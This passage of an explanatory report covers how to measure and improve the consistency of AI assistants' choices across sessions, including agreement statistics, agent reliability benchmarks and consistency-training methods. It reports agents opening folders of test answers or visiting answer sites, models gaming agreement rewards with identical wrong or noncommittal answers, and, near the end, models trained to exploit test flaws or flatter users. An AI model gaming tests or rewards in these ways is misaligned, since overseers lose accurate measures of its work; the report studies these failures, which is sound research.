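The underspecification was also mostly artificial. Experts checked the rewritten tasks, but removing a requirement on purpose may leave a different kind of gap than a user leaves by accident. The mixed-list task shows that the problem also occurs in unaltered requests. On LiveCodeBench, however, removing information hardly changed how often the models agreed on a wrong answer. They already did so on up to 32% of the original problems, probably because the problems are hard, so a model can also give a unanimous wrong answer when it understands the request but can't solve the problem.

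### Evidence from newer models

The models that Richter and Papadakis used have since been replaced. The closest test on current models is the database study by Xu and colleagues, who used Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. They wrote requests in sets of three that differed only in one choice. One request left the choice open, and the other two each asked for a particular interpretation.

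For example, "the average rental price per day" could mean the average of each film's daily price, or the average price divided by the average rental period. If one film costs $6 for two days and another costs $6 for six days, the first method gives $2.00 and the second gives $1.50. All four models used the first method when the request didn't specify which to use.

Xu and colleagues drew five answers to the open request from each model on 55 randomly chosen sets. No model's five answers included both interpretations in more than 14 sets. When the prompt asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to state its assumptions and give any alternatives, one answer per set included both interpretations in 34 sets. Asking once for the alternatives therefore revealed both interpretations far more often than running the request five times.

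Across all 204 sets in the study, a model that left out an interpretation could calculate it correctly on request 72% to 94% of the time. A model's repeated answers can therefore agree even when it is able to carry out the alternative.

A second model may also help less with ambiguity than it did with the factual mistakes that Tan and colleagues studied. On 17 of the 79 BIRD questions, all four models chose the interpretation that the benchmark counts as wrong. Models trained on similar text may tend to interpret requests in the same way even if they have different gaps in their knowledge.

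The same problem appears with ordinary factual questions. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compares three versions of 539 questions: one with a single correct answer, one with several, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War", and an ambiguous one that leaves out details needed to answer. In the main test, five older models looked less certain when a question had several correct answers. They looked more certain on ambiguous questions than on questions they got wrong, because they settled on one reading and repeated it. In a smaller test with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, including ambiguous questions again made the confidence measures less reliable.

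The older models almost never asked for the missing details, and GPT-4.1 didn't ask once in 539 questions. But the prompt called for only a short, one-sentence answer, which would discourage anyone from asking a question.

### What a user can infer

Disagreement and agreement are not equally informative. Suppose half of a team's requests are underspecified. Programs for a clear request all match 90% of the time, and programs for an underspecified one match 60% of the time, a rate within the range on the altered MBPP tasks. If the programs match, the chance that the request was underspecified is

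0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.40

The programs matched, but this lowers the chance that the request was unclear only from 50% to 40%. If they had differed, the chance would have risen to 80%, assuming that programs written for a clear request match 90% of the time. If bugs reduced that rate to 70%, disagreement would raise the chance to only 57%.

A user who sees two runs differ can infer that the model hasn't settled on one answer, and should look at where the results diverge. If either result would do, as with Python and Go for someone with no other scripts, nothing is wrong. If only one would do, either the request left out a detail or the model made a mistake. Adding the detail and running the request again can help tell which. In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025), clarifying a question greatly reduced disagreement when the question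 had been ambiguous, but had little effect when the model lacked the knowledge to answer it.

If ten runs agree, the next one probably will too. That helps the user plan, but it doesn't show that the request ruled out the alternatives or that the assistant chose the right one. To check that, the user could ask what other readings the request allows, or give an example of the result they want. For the mixed list, it would be enough to say that 3, 7.5, "pear", 5 should return 5.

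## How to measure stability across sessions

The basic test is to send an assistant the same request in many separate sessions and count how often it makes each choice. Most of the work is in picking the requests, keeping the sessions independent and deciding what counts as the same choice.

### Setting up the runs

A test request should be one that people send, and it should leave the choice being measured to the assistant. "Write a Python script that renames my photos" can't show which language an assistant prefers. *Precedent or Intent?* offers a good model for the rest of the design. For each of its six choices, the researchers defined two options before running any agent and wrote hidden tests that accept either one. If an agent had to return a task's identifier, for example, the tests accepted both the number 1 and the text "1". The researchers could then record separately whether the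 program worked and which option the agent took.

The tester should also list the possible outcomes in advance, including asking the user, offering several options and failing to finish. An assistant that asks in half the runs and picks Python in the rest would look perfectly stable if the tester dropped the runs in which it asked.

Each run needs a new session and a fresh copy of the files, with memory switched off. If the first run leaves rename.py in the folder, the second will probably use Python too. *Identical Runs, Different Results* gave every run its own container, a sealed-off computing environment, with no network access except to the model. Runs will also agree if they copy the same answer, even if the agent would otherwise have made different choices. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public dashboard of test results, reports that agents could open a folder containing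 the correct answers to one test, and that many runs went straight to websites that hosted the answers.

Stored responses cause a similar problem. Some test tools save the answer to a request and return it whenever they receive the same request, so ten runs produce ten copies of one answer. The tester has to turn off this storage. Reusing the computation for the opening of a prompt is less serious, because the model still writes a new answer.

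The model version, standing instructions, tools, temperature and reasoning effort should stay the same throughout and match what users get. Full control is impossible with a hosted model. *Identical Runs, Different Results* fixed the agent versions and model names, but the company serving a model can change the software behind that name at any time. Alternating the conditions helps, because if all the runs with the original wording take place on Monday and all those with a new wording on Tuesday, an unannounced change on Monday night will look like an effect of the wording.

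### From counts to scores

Suppose ten runs of the photo request produce seven Python scripts, two in TypeScript and one in Go. Pairwise agreement is the number of matching pairs of runs divided by the number of all pairs:

A = Σ n_i (n_i − 1) / (n (n − 1))

where n_i is the number of runs that took option i and n is the total. Here that gives (7 × 6 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 0) / (10 × 9) = 44/90, or about 0.49. Squaring the observed shares and adding them would give 0.54, which is too high as an estimate because it counts each run as agreeing with itself. The difference shrinks as the number of runs grows. Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, use a general version of this statistic, in which two results can also match partially, with a score between 0 and 1.

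The share of the most common choice is easier to explain:

M = max(n_i) / n = 7/10 = 0.70

Small samples inflate the share of the most common answer. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) asked 19 model configurations each of its questions about healthcare decisions ten times. The median share of the most common answer was between 63% and 84%, depending on the question, and the paper compares this with a chance level of 20% for questions with five options. But a model that picked among five options at random would have an average top share of about 38% in ten trials, because the most common answer nearly always makes up more than 20% of the sample. Its pairwise agreement would still average 20%.

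*Entropy* measures how widely the choices are spread:

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

where p_i is the share of runs that took option i. For the photo tool it is about 1.16 bits. An assistant that always makes the same choice has an entropy of zero, and one that splits evenly between two options has an entropy of one. Raising 2 to the power of H gives an equivalent number of equally likely options, here about 2.2.

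Two assistants with the same top share can differ in entropy and pairwise agreement. Suppose both choose Python 70% of the time, but one uses Go for the rest and the other splits the rest equally among three languages. The top share is 0.70 for both. Pairwise agreement is 0.58 for the first and 0.52 for the second, and entropy is 0.88 bits for the first and 1.36 bits for the second.

For tasks that an agent either passes or fails, researchers often report *pass^k*, the probability that k attempts at a task all succeed. If c of n recorded runs succeeded, the estimate is

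pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs from c. With eight successes in ten runs and k = 3, this is 56/120, or about 0.47. The similar-looking *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. In this example pass@3 is 1, because there are only two failures and any three runs must include a success. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), a pass^k far below pass@k suggests that success depends heavily on chance.

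Researchers average pass^k, the chance that an agent solves a task in all k attempts, over many tasks. This average can differ between agents with the same success rate. An agent that always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the others has a pass^3 of 0.80, while one with an 80% chance of solving any task on each attempt has a pass^3 of 0.51.

### Converting a three-run result

Some studies report only how often all their runs agreed. Three runs form three pairs. If all three runs match, so do all three pairs, and if two runs match, one pair in three does. In the Claude Code study from February 2026, all three runs picked the same tool in 73% of cases, two did in 25%, and all three differed in the rest. Pairwise agreement was therefore

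0.73 × 1 + 0.25 × 1/3 ≈ 0.81

The method gives the right result for *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), which reports both unanimous and pairwise agreement. Claude Opus 4.5 judged the same comparisons three times, and all three runs chose the same winner in 76.3% of cases. If each comparison had two possible winners, the other 23.7% were two-to-one splits, in which one of the three pairs of runs agrees. Pairwise agreement would then be 0.763 + 0.237/3 = 0.842, which matches the 84.2% reported in the paper.

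Agreement can be far lower when the instructions are ambiguous. *DRIP-R* (2026) gave four models retail cases in which the shop's policy allowed more than one decision. Over three runs of 98 cases, pairwise agreement averaged 44.7% and ranged from 28.6% for GPT-OSS-120B to 69.5% for GPT-4.1.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose every run makes the same choice. If all the other options together have probability q, the chance that k runs miss them is (1 − q)^k. This falls below 5% when q is above 1 − 0.05^(1/k), so with 95% confidence the probability of any other behaviour is below that figure:

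| Runs, all with the same choice | Other behaviour could still have a probability of up to |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |

For larger samples, dividing three by the number of runs gives nearly the same bound. The calculation assumes the tester named the expected choice before the runs. With only three runs, naming it afterwards makes the bound somewhat too low.

The number of runs a tester needs depends on the consequences of a rare choice. Ten may be enough to check which language the assistant chooses for a photo tool. But even if none of 300 runs produces a tool that overwrites the original photos, the probability of getting one could still be just under 1%, which would affect nearly 1,000 of every 100,000 users.

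When the choices vary, the tester usually wants to know how often each one occurs. If an assistant uses Python 70% of the time, the tester can estimate that share to within about 28 percentage points either way with ten runs, and to within about nine with 100.

Comparing two assistants takes many more. *Identical Runs, Different Results* uses a common approximation for the number of runs each one needs:

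runs = 16 × variance / gap²

The number of runs needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two assistants depends on the variance of a single run and the size of the difference. In one study, researchers had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. Telling two agents apart on the same model would have taken between 39 and 113 runs of each. With only three runs of each, the weaker combination of agent and model came out ahead in 28% to 44% of comparisons. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether the assistant used Python, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share of runs with a "yes". Telling a 70% share from a 60% share therefore takes about 360 runs of each assistant.

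An average over many requests needs fewer runs of each. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), which studies how models choose between gambles, queried each model ten times under each condition and found that raising this to 50 made little difference to its overall results. Having too few requests is a bigger problem than having too few runs. In *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro played from 119 Chinese chess positions three times each and succeeded all three times in 5.9% of them, a measure called pass^3. In random samples of only ten positions, pass^3 was zero about half the time.

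Repeating one request also doesn't show how the assistant handles other requests. A test that runs 20 requests 100 times each produces 2,000 results, but it has a sample of only 20 for drawing conclusions about requests in general. Raj and colleagues therefore calculate their margin of error from the variation between tasks.

### Labelling the choice

Two Python scripts with different comments reflect the same choice of language, but comparing their text would count them as different. Raj and colleagues note that outputs can be judged equivalent because they share wording, have similar meanings or pass the same tests, and that testers should pick the standard that suits the use. For a default, the best label is usually the option chosen, such as Python. A program can read the language from the file and the library from the line that loads it. It can also check whether each version of the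 photo tool includes subfolders in "my photos" by running it on a folder that contains one and seeing which files changed.

Many studies instead have a language model read each response and record the choice. Random labelling errors can make stable choices look variable, as they may have done in the Claude Code study, but a biased labeller can make variable choices look stable. For example, a labeller that records Redis whenever a response mentions it will also count responses that mention Redis only as a possible later replacement.

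Labelling the same transcripts again shows how much of the variation comes from the labeller. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) did this with the model that judged its agents' success. The agents' success rates had standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 percentage points when only the judging was repeated, and 1.21 and 0.70 points when the whole test was repeated. The settings differed slightly between the two experiments, but repeating the judging alone seems to have changed the scores about as much as repeating the whole test. Repeated labelling can't reveal a bias, because a biased labeller makes the same mistake each time, so someone has to check a sample by hand, preferably without knowing which model or wording produced it.

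### Changing one thing at a time

To find out whether wording matters, the tester has to repeat each wording several times. Otherwise, a change from Python to TypeScript could be the variation that any two runs would show. Suppose an assistant's choices are split 70/20/10 among Python, TypeScript and Go when the user types "photos", and 40/50/10 when they type "pictures". Two runs agree 54% of the time with the first wording and 42% with the second, an average of 48%. The chance that a run with one wording matches a run with the other is

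0.7 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.39

If the wording had no effect, agreement between wordings would also be 48%, so the change of wording lowers agreement by nine percentage points. Raj and colleagues also compare agreement within conditions with agreement between them to test whether a change alters the sequence of actions an agent takes.

They also tested changes to the instruction separately from changes to the surroundings, using GPT-5-mini and Kimi-K2 as agents on programming, data and tool-use tasks. When they paraphrased the instruction, translated it into another language and back, or added irrelevant text, an agent's pass-or-fail results usually matched between versions 75% to 90% of the time. Changes to the surroundings had larger effects. When Kimi-K2 had to fetch the description of a software problem from an issue tracker instead of reading it in the prompt, agreement was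 about 60%. When it had to write its tool calls in the XML data format instead of JSON, it passed almost none of the tasks because its XML was malformed. If the researchers had changed the format and the wording together, they might have attributed the failures to the wording.

Their formal test checks whether an agent is perfectly consistent, so an agent fails if its choices differ even once. That result is rarely useful, because users need to know how often the choices differ.

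Changing the context can alter more than the tester intends. In *Precedent or Intent?*, adding examples to the existing code also changed which files contained an example. To separate the two effects, the researchers moved a fixed number of examples between files.

### Consistency scores for agents

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed framework for measuring agents' consistency. The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, and they used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model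 allowed it.

*Outcome consistency* measures whether an agent gets the same result each time it attempts a task. If it succeeds in a share p of its runs, its score on that task is

(2p − 1)²

An agent scores 1 on a task if all five runs succeed or all five fail, and 0.36 if four of the five succeed. According to the Princeton dashboard, an earlier version of the formula overestimated the variation so much that any task whose runs didn't all end the same way scored zero. The range of 30% to 75% in the researchers' introductory article probably predates this correction. On the current dashboard, outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. With five runs per task, that means two runs of the same task ended the same way about 72% to 92% of the time.

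*Trajectory consistency* compares the agent's actions across runs, with one score for how often each type of action occurred and another for the order. Suppose one run reads a file, edits it and runs a test, while another edits, reads and then tests. Both use the same actions equally often, so the first score is 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two changes out of three steps, so the second score is 0.33. *Resource consistency* compares the use of resources such as money and time. For each resource, it divides the standard deviation of the amount used by the average. It then averages these ratios and converts the result, x, to a score with exp(−x). An average ratio of 0.2 gives a score of 0.82.

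| Measure | Range across the 15 agents |
|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.55–0.87 |
| Trajectory, types of action | 0.77–0.90 |
| Trajectory, order of actions | 0.58–0.78 |
| Resources | 0.68–0.81 |

Agents are therefore more consistent in which actions they take than in the order they take them. Rabanser and colleagues also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can solve a task in more ways.

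Newer models improved more in accuracy than in consistency. The dashboard's pages *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* show accuracy rising from 60.3% to 79.5%, while outcome consistency rose only from 0.795 to 0.829. Consistency also varies with the kind of task. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives a combined consistency score of 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on the other benchmark.

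An agent can have a high consistency score and still perform badly. The least accurate agent on the dashboard succeeded 16.7% of the time, but its outcome consistency was 0.80, higher than that of ten others, because it kept failing the same tasks. The scores may also overstate the consistency users would see, since many products don't run at temperature zero.

Rabanser and colleagues measure the effect of rewording by dividing accuracy on paraphrased tasks by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. GPT-5.5 scored 1 on τ-bench. An agent that failed five tasks it had solved in the original wording and solved five it had failed would also score 1, so the ratio can't show whether rewording changed the results of individual tasks.

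### Repeated success on a computer

Computer-use agents operate ordinary programs by looking at the screen and controlling the mouse and keyboard. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran these agents repeatedly on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. An agent based on GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, but solved only about 36% in all ten.

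The researchers then tested possible causes. Removing the randomness from sampling and batching raised pass^3 for two small models, from 12.5% to 18.0% and from 15.2% to 20.5%, but lowered it for a third, from 22.2% to 16.6%. Making the instructions more explicit raised it for all three stronger models they tried, from 45.4% to 57.6% for GPT-5, from 61.2% to 67.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 35.7% to 38.2% for Kimi 2.5. They used the grading program to write the clearer instructions, so some of the gain may come from telling agents what the grader would check. Still, part of the apparent unreliability came from a gap in the request, which different runs filled differently.

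They also counted how many tasks became reliable after each change and how many stopped being reliable. These counts show gains and losses that would cancel out in a ratio of averages.

A newer model repeats its successes much more often. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on each of 50 OSWorld tasks. It fully solved 42 tasks every time and two tasks four times, and it never fully solved the other six. Its pass^5 was 84% and its pass@5 was 88%, so almost none of its failures were due to chance.

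### The same success with different choices

One of those 50 tasks was to clean up a column of film titles in a spreadsheet. GPT-6 Astra got full marks in all five runs, but it used 7, 6, 5, 6 and 2 batches of actions. In the longest run it entered formulas one row at a time, and in the shortest it selected the whole column and filled it with one formula. Any measure based on success would be perfect for this task, even though the method changed from run to run.

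An assistant can score perfectly on success metrics while its defaults vary between sessions. If the photo tool works equally well in Python, TypeScript and Go, an assistant that splits its choices 70/20/10 has a pass^k of 1 for every k and an outcome consistency of 1, but its pairwise agreement on language is 0.54. If it chose evenly among ten languages, agreement would fall to 0.10 and the success scores would not change. Conversely, an assistant that always writes Python but introduces a serious bug in half its runs has perfect agreement on language and an outcome consistency of zero.

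Measures of trajectory don't necessarily fill this gap. An agent may create a file, run it and fix an error in the same order whether it writes Python or Go, so a record that lists only the types of action will be identical in both cases. Raj and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after finding runs that called the same tool with slightly different settings. They call for measures that include the content of each command.

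### Consistency across different tasks

Someone who builds a booking system over ten sessions sends ten different requests, so a test of stability should compare different requests rather than repeat one. In *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, Banerjee and Raichura (2026) studied whether an agent works in a similar way from one task to another. They used 9,191 recorded attempts at software problems by six older agent systems, and described each attempt by 12 features, such as the number of steps and the share spent editing files. They trained a program to predict success from these features, calculated how much each feature contributed to each prediction, and compared the patterns of contributions. A score of 1 means that the features contributed in the same proportions to every prediction compared.

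| System | Across all tasks | Repeated attempts at one task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Llama 405B | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| Llama 70B | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| Llama 8B | 0.09 | 0.32 |

The Llama systems were moderately consistent when they repeated a task but had almost no common approach across tasks. Success rates would not have shown this. GPT-4o solved 25% of its tasks and scored 0.81 for consistency across tasks, while Llama 405B solved 26% and scored 0.07.

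The size of the gap depends heavily on the method. When Banerjee and Raichura compared the 12 features directly, all six systems scored between 0.28 and 0.54, and the Llama systems no longer differed clearly from the others. The three Llama systems also ran in the same agent software, which may explain part of the difference.

For the booking system, testing the default directly would be more useful than giving a general score for working style. The tester could send each of the ten requests several times, each time in an empty folder, and record how the program stores times. The tester should then calculate pairwise agreement between runs that received different requests.

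## How to make choices more stable, and what that can damage

If an AI assistant keeps storing a booking system's times in different formats in separate sessions, the company that trains the model can try to make the model's choices more stable. The company building the booking system usually can't retrain the model, but it can change the model's settings and test the results.

### Why ordinary training leaves defaults free

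After a model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it to answer requests. In supervised training, the model learns to reproduce a sample response to each request. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own responses, a program or another model scores them, and high-scoring responses become more likely. Both methods normally treat each response separately.

Suppose the score for a photo tool depends only on whether it works. A working Python script earns 1 and so does a working Go program. If the model chooses Python with probability p, its average reward is

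p × 1 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1

The result is the same for every p, so an assistant that always writes Python gets no more reward than one that picks a language at random. In practice the scores are rarely this even, because code in one language may fail slightly more often or get a higher score from the scoring model. But when two options do score equally, the reward doesn't train the assistant to choose one consistently.

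Ordinary training makes models more consistent on questions with only one right answer. *Beyond Compression* (2026) gave models three rewordings of each mathematics problem and 16 attempts at each rewording. Before the later stages of training, one small Qwen3 model solved all three rewordings for 26% of the problems, and afterwards it did so for 84%. The gain was smaller for a model specialised in mathematics, from 5% to 20%. Sessions that all reach the right answer agree automatically, but this can't happen with a choice between Python and Go, because neither is the only right answer.

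A reward for agreement breaks the tie. If two sessions earn a bonus of 1 whenever they choose the same language, the average bonus is

p² + (1 − p)²

This is 0.50 for an even split, 0.52 for a 60/40 split and 1 for an assistant that always makes the same choice. Training would therefore push a model that starts with 60% Python toward using only Python. A model that starts with 60% Go would end up using only Go and earn the same bonus, so the training reinforces whichever option the model already chose most often.

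*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a similar result for training that rewards the most common answer. The probability of the model's most likely answer approaches 1, whether or not that answer is correct. The effect is weaker if training also penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. With a reward of 1 for the leading option and a penalty weight of 1, a 60/40 split would become about 80/20. *SIMIT* (2026) shows that, in this idealised setting, repeating the update doesn't move the split any further, though a correct minority answer still ends up less likely than before training.

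An agreement bonus can also have no effect. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), a correct answer to a yes-or-no question earned 1 and agreement earned less than 0.5. The correct answer always scored higher, and training compared only answers to the same question, so the bonus made no difference. An agreement bonus matters most where the usual reward scores the options equally, as it does with many defaults.

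### A score for how responses fit together

*Consistency training* scores a model on how its responses to related inputs fit together, in addition to scoring each response alone. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a general objective for it:

maximise L(θ) + λ × E[φ(x₁ … x_n, y₁ … y_n)]

Here θ stands for the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and L is the usual training goal. The x's are related requests, the y's are the model's responses, and φ scores how well the responses fit together. E is the average over many sampled responses, and λ sets how much the consistency score counts. In the simplest version, φ is 0 if the responses fit and −1 if they don't. If an assistant chooses among three languages 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, a φ that requires two sessions to use the same language would average −0.46.

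Responses can be consistent without being identical. A developer could require a coding tool to use the same programming language in every empty folder, but to match the existing code in a folder that already has some.

Pres and colleagues argue that judging whether responses are consistent with each other is often easier than writing the ideal response. Another model could detect that two booking pages store times in different formats without being told which format the company wants. But the resulting score wouldn't help choose between the formats.

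The paper recommends that developers target particular inconsistencies, such as an answer that changes because the user has expressed an opinion, rather than aim for perfect consistency. Its case studies cover problems such as flattery, factual contradictions and overconfidence, where the inconsistency is itself a sign of error. The argument for training away an even split between Python and Go is weaker, because neither choice is a mistake.

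Too high a value of λ can also preserve an inferior choice. Suppose Go programs work 97% of the time, Python scripts work 95%, and a model starts out choosing Python 60% of the time. Training with the usual goal would slowly move it toward Go. With λ at 0.5, the pull toward agreement outweighs the difference in quality whenever Python's share is above 51%, so the model would end up always using Python.

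### Rewarding similar answers to reworded questions

Someone who asks a bank's assistant "How do I close my savings account?" should get the same instructions as someone who asks how to shut the account down. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) describes a way to train systems to answer consistently when a question is reworded. These systems look up documents before answering, so a new phrasing can change both the documents they find and the answer they give.

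The method, *Paraphrased Set GRPO*, builds on a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a request and compares their scores. The researchers had a model write six phrasings of each question and sampled four answers to each phrasing. An answer's reward is its average similarity to the answers given to the other phrasings:

r_ij = 1/((n − 1)g) × Σ_{u≠i} Σ_m sim(o_ij, o_um)

where o_ij is answer j to phrasing i, n is the number of phrasings, g is the number of answers to each, and sim measures how many words or short phrases two answers share. With six phrasings and four answers, each answer has 20 others to match. To save computing time, the researchers compared it with only three of them.

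For short factual questions they added a reward for correct answers. For long explanations they rewarded similarity alone, with a small penalty for moving away from the original model. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model:

| Questions | Reward for correct answers | Agreement between phrasings | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (short answers) | Yes | 77.8% → 91.3% | 56% → 77% |
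| ELI5 (long explanations) | No | 62.8% → 72.7% | 74% → 78% |
| Natural Questions (long answers) | No | 53.2% → 59.3% | 61% → 59% |

Another model judged whether two answers gave the same information. In a separate test on TriviaQA with a smaller model, rewarding accuracy alone raised agreement from 73% to 75%, rewarding similarity alone raised it to 79%, and rewarding both raised it to about 82%.

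The researchers suggest that similarity training can improve accuracy because a correct answer is more likely than an invented one to recur when the phrasing and documents change. That explanation doesn't apply to choosing a programming language, where the most common option isn't the correct one.

They acknowledge that the method can make a model consistently wrong, but consider this better than being wrong in a different way each time. That is debatable, because contradictions can warn users that something is wrong, as happened in the study by Kim and colleagues.

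*Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) also trains without correct answers, and reports that this raised agreement between answers to differently worded prompts by 11.62% on average.

### Reusing the same random numbers

Sampling software normally draws new random numbers for every session. *Waste Not, Want Not* (de Mijolla, Saddiq and Moore, 2025) reuses the same numbers across different prompts, which makes choices more alike without any training.

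The method draws tokens at random in a different way. The software takes the logarithm of each token's probability, adds a random number from the *Gumbel distribution*, and picks the token with the highest total. Each token is still chosen with exactly its original probability. But if two sessions use the same random numbers, a token that gets a large number in the first also gets it in the second.

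In the previous section's example, "photos" led to a 70/20/10 split among Python, TypeScript and Go, and "pictures" led to 40/50/10. A "photos" session and a "pictures" session chose the same language 39% of the time. If a single token determined the language, sharing the random numbers would raise this agreement to about 68%, according to a formula that de Mijolla and colleagues prove. No method could exceed 70% without changing at least one of the distributions.

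Real answers contain many tokens, and if one answer opens with a short greeting, its later words no longer line up with the other's. The full method therefore reuses the numbers. After each token, it replaces only that token's number and rescales the rest so that the probabilities stay correct. If the numbers make "Python" more likely to be chosen, they keep doing so until the word appears.

On pairs of reworded questions, recycling raised the average similarity of Mistral 7B's answers from 72.0 to 80.9 on a scale of 100. For a chat version of Llama 3, which was already more consistent, similarity rose from 85.6 to 87.4. The researchers also gave Mistral 7B 20 coding questions that didn't depend on a particular language. Answers to two different questions agreed on whether to use Python 67% of the time with ordinary sampling and 73% with recycled numbers. Agreement on whether to start directly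 with code rose from 50% to 73%.

The method therefore makes choices more stable when a request is reworded. It also helps somewhat across different requests, which is what the ten sessions on the booking system need. An identical prompt gets an identical answer, apart from rounding differences, so users who dislike a result can't get another by starting again unless the software changes the random numbers.

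The random numbers also determine which option the model picks. If a company used one set for everybody, all users who typed the same photo request would get the same language, with a 10% chance that it was Go. If each user had a separate set, about 70% of them would get Python, 20% TypeScript and 10% Go, and each would keep getting the same one. Either way, the company needs control of the sampling software, which customers of hosted models usually don't have.

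### Rewarding one chosen option

A developer can avoid a contest between options by deciding in advance which one should win. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes an early reasoning model that mixed English and Chinese in its written reasoning. For the next model, the company added a *language consistency reward*:

reward = words in the target language / all words

The reward applies to the reasoning, so it encourages consistency within one response. It doesn't directly target stability across runs, rewordings or model versions. Sessions should still become more alike if they share a target language, because the reward favors that language.

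DeepSeek tested the reward on a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model. The reward kept the model's reasoning mostly in one language, whereas without it the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. Mathematics scores were about the same, but scores on a coding benchmark fell slightly. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer reasoning they can read.

A developer could use the same approach for other defaults, for example by rewarding programs that store times in universal time. This would work for a few defaults that have a good reason behind them. Doing it for thousands of small choices would take a lot of work, and every customer would get the developer's preferences.

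None of these three methods is designed to keep a default the same in the next version of a model, which may be difficult. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) reports that repeating the same reinforcement learning produced models that differed much more in how often they admitted failure than in how well they did the task. A default that the reward doesn't measure could also change between versions.

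The researchers reduced the differences by penalising a model for moving away from a reference model when its response was well-formed but failed the task. This made models with 1.5 billion parameters worse at the task and models with 7 billion parameters slightly better. A similar penalty might help a new version of an assistant keep the previous version's defaults, but it could also preserve that version's faults.

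### Agreement on an empty or wrong answer

Pres and colleagues warn that a model can score well on consistency by giving overly cautious answers that commit to very little. For example, an assistant that answers every request for a tool with "there are many ways to do this" is perfectly consistent. Pres and colleagues recommend also rewarding helpful and specific answers during consistency training, or limiting how far the model can move from its original behaviour.

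Models have exploited rewards for agreement. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), a model trained to match the most common answer to mathematics problems learned to give the same wrong final answer, while its reasoning stayed largely intact. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), a small model trained with agreement or majority rewards on 64 multiple-choice questions mostly settled on one letter for all of them.

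Testing whether a coding assistant's program works would rule out empty answers, but the assistant could still settle on a poor option that passes the tests. *RESTRAIN* (2025) found that the smaller the lead of the most common answer to a mathematics problem, the less likely that answer was to be correct. Agreement training has the most room to change a default when options are nearly tied, but that is also when an option's lead is the weakest evidence that it is better.

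Because long explanations have no simple test of success, *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* recommends checking accuracy on separate questions during training. One warning sign is that answers share more and more words while becoming less accurate or agreeing less in content. Researchers can't detect this problem from the consistency reward, because the reward is highest when the model has the most freedom to exploit it.

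### Losing useful sensitivity to context

A model that ignores irrelevant details may also learn to ignore relevant ones. *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (2026) points out that instructions and examples in a prompt work because models are sensitive to context, which also lets misleading details change an answer.

When a developer trains a model to treat two requests as equivalent, the model learns to ignore the details that distinguish them. Claude Fable 5, for example, handled "add feature flags" differently from a question about which service to use. If a developer labelled those prompts as paraphrases, training would penalise the model for responding to them differently. Treating translations as equivalent carries a similar risk, because a request in Chinese may come from someone whose customers are in China.

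Pres and colleagues say it is an open question when consistency becomes harmful rigidity. They partly address it by defining φ so that responses have to change when a relevant detail changes. In one of their examples, users who state the same values should get compatible answers, while users with different values can get different ones. They say users should state their values themselves and that a model shouldn't infer them from protected characteristics.

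For the photo tool, training would need two kinds of pairs of examples. In one, only an irrelevant detail differs, such as "photos" and "pictures", and the choice should stay the same. In the other, one folder contains TypeScript code and the other doesn't, and the choice may change. Requiring the same answer in every context would leave the model little to say on some requests. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) argues that keeping only the parts of an answer that hold in every context may leave nothing useful if there are too many contexts.

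### When training entrenches a fault

Training that rewards a model for agreement does not penalise a fault that appears in every session. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested whether such training makes faults worse. *Misalignment* here means behaviour that conflicts with what developers or users want.

They first trained open models to misbehave in one of four ways, producing 108 faulty models. Some exploited flaws in tests, for instance with code that recognised the test cases. Some gave broadly harmful answers after training on a narrow subject such as risky financial advice. Some judged restaurant reviews by an irrelevant word. Others confirmed a user's wrong answer to a mathematics problem, which is a form of *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

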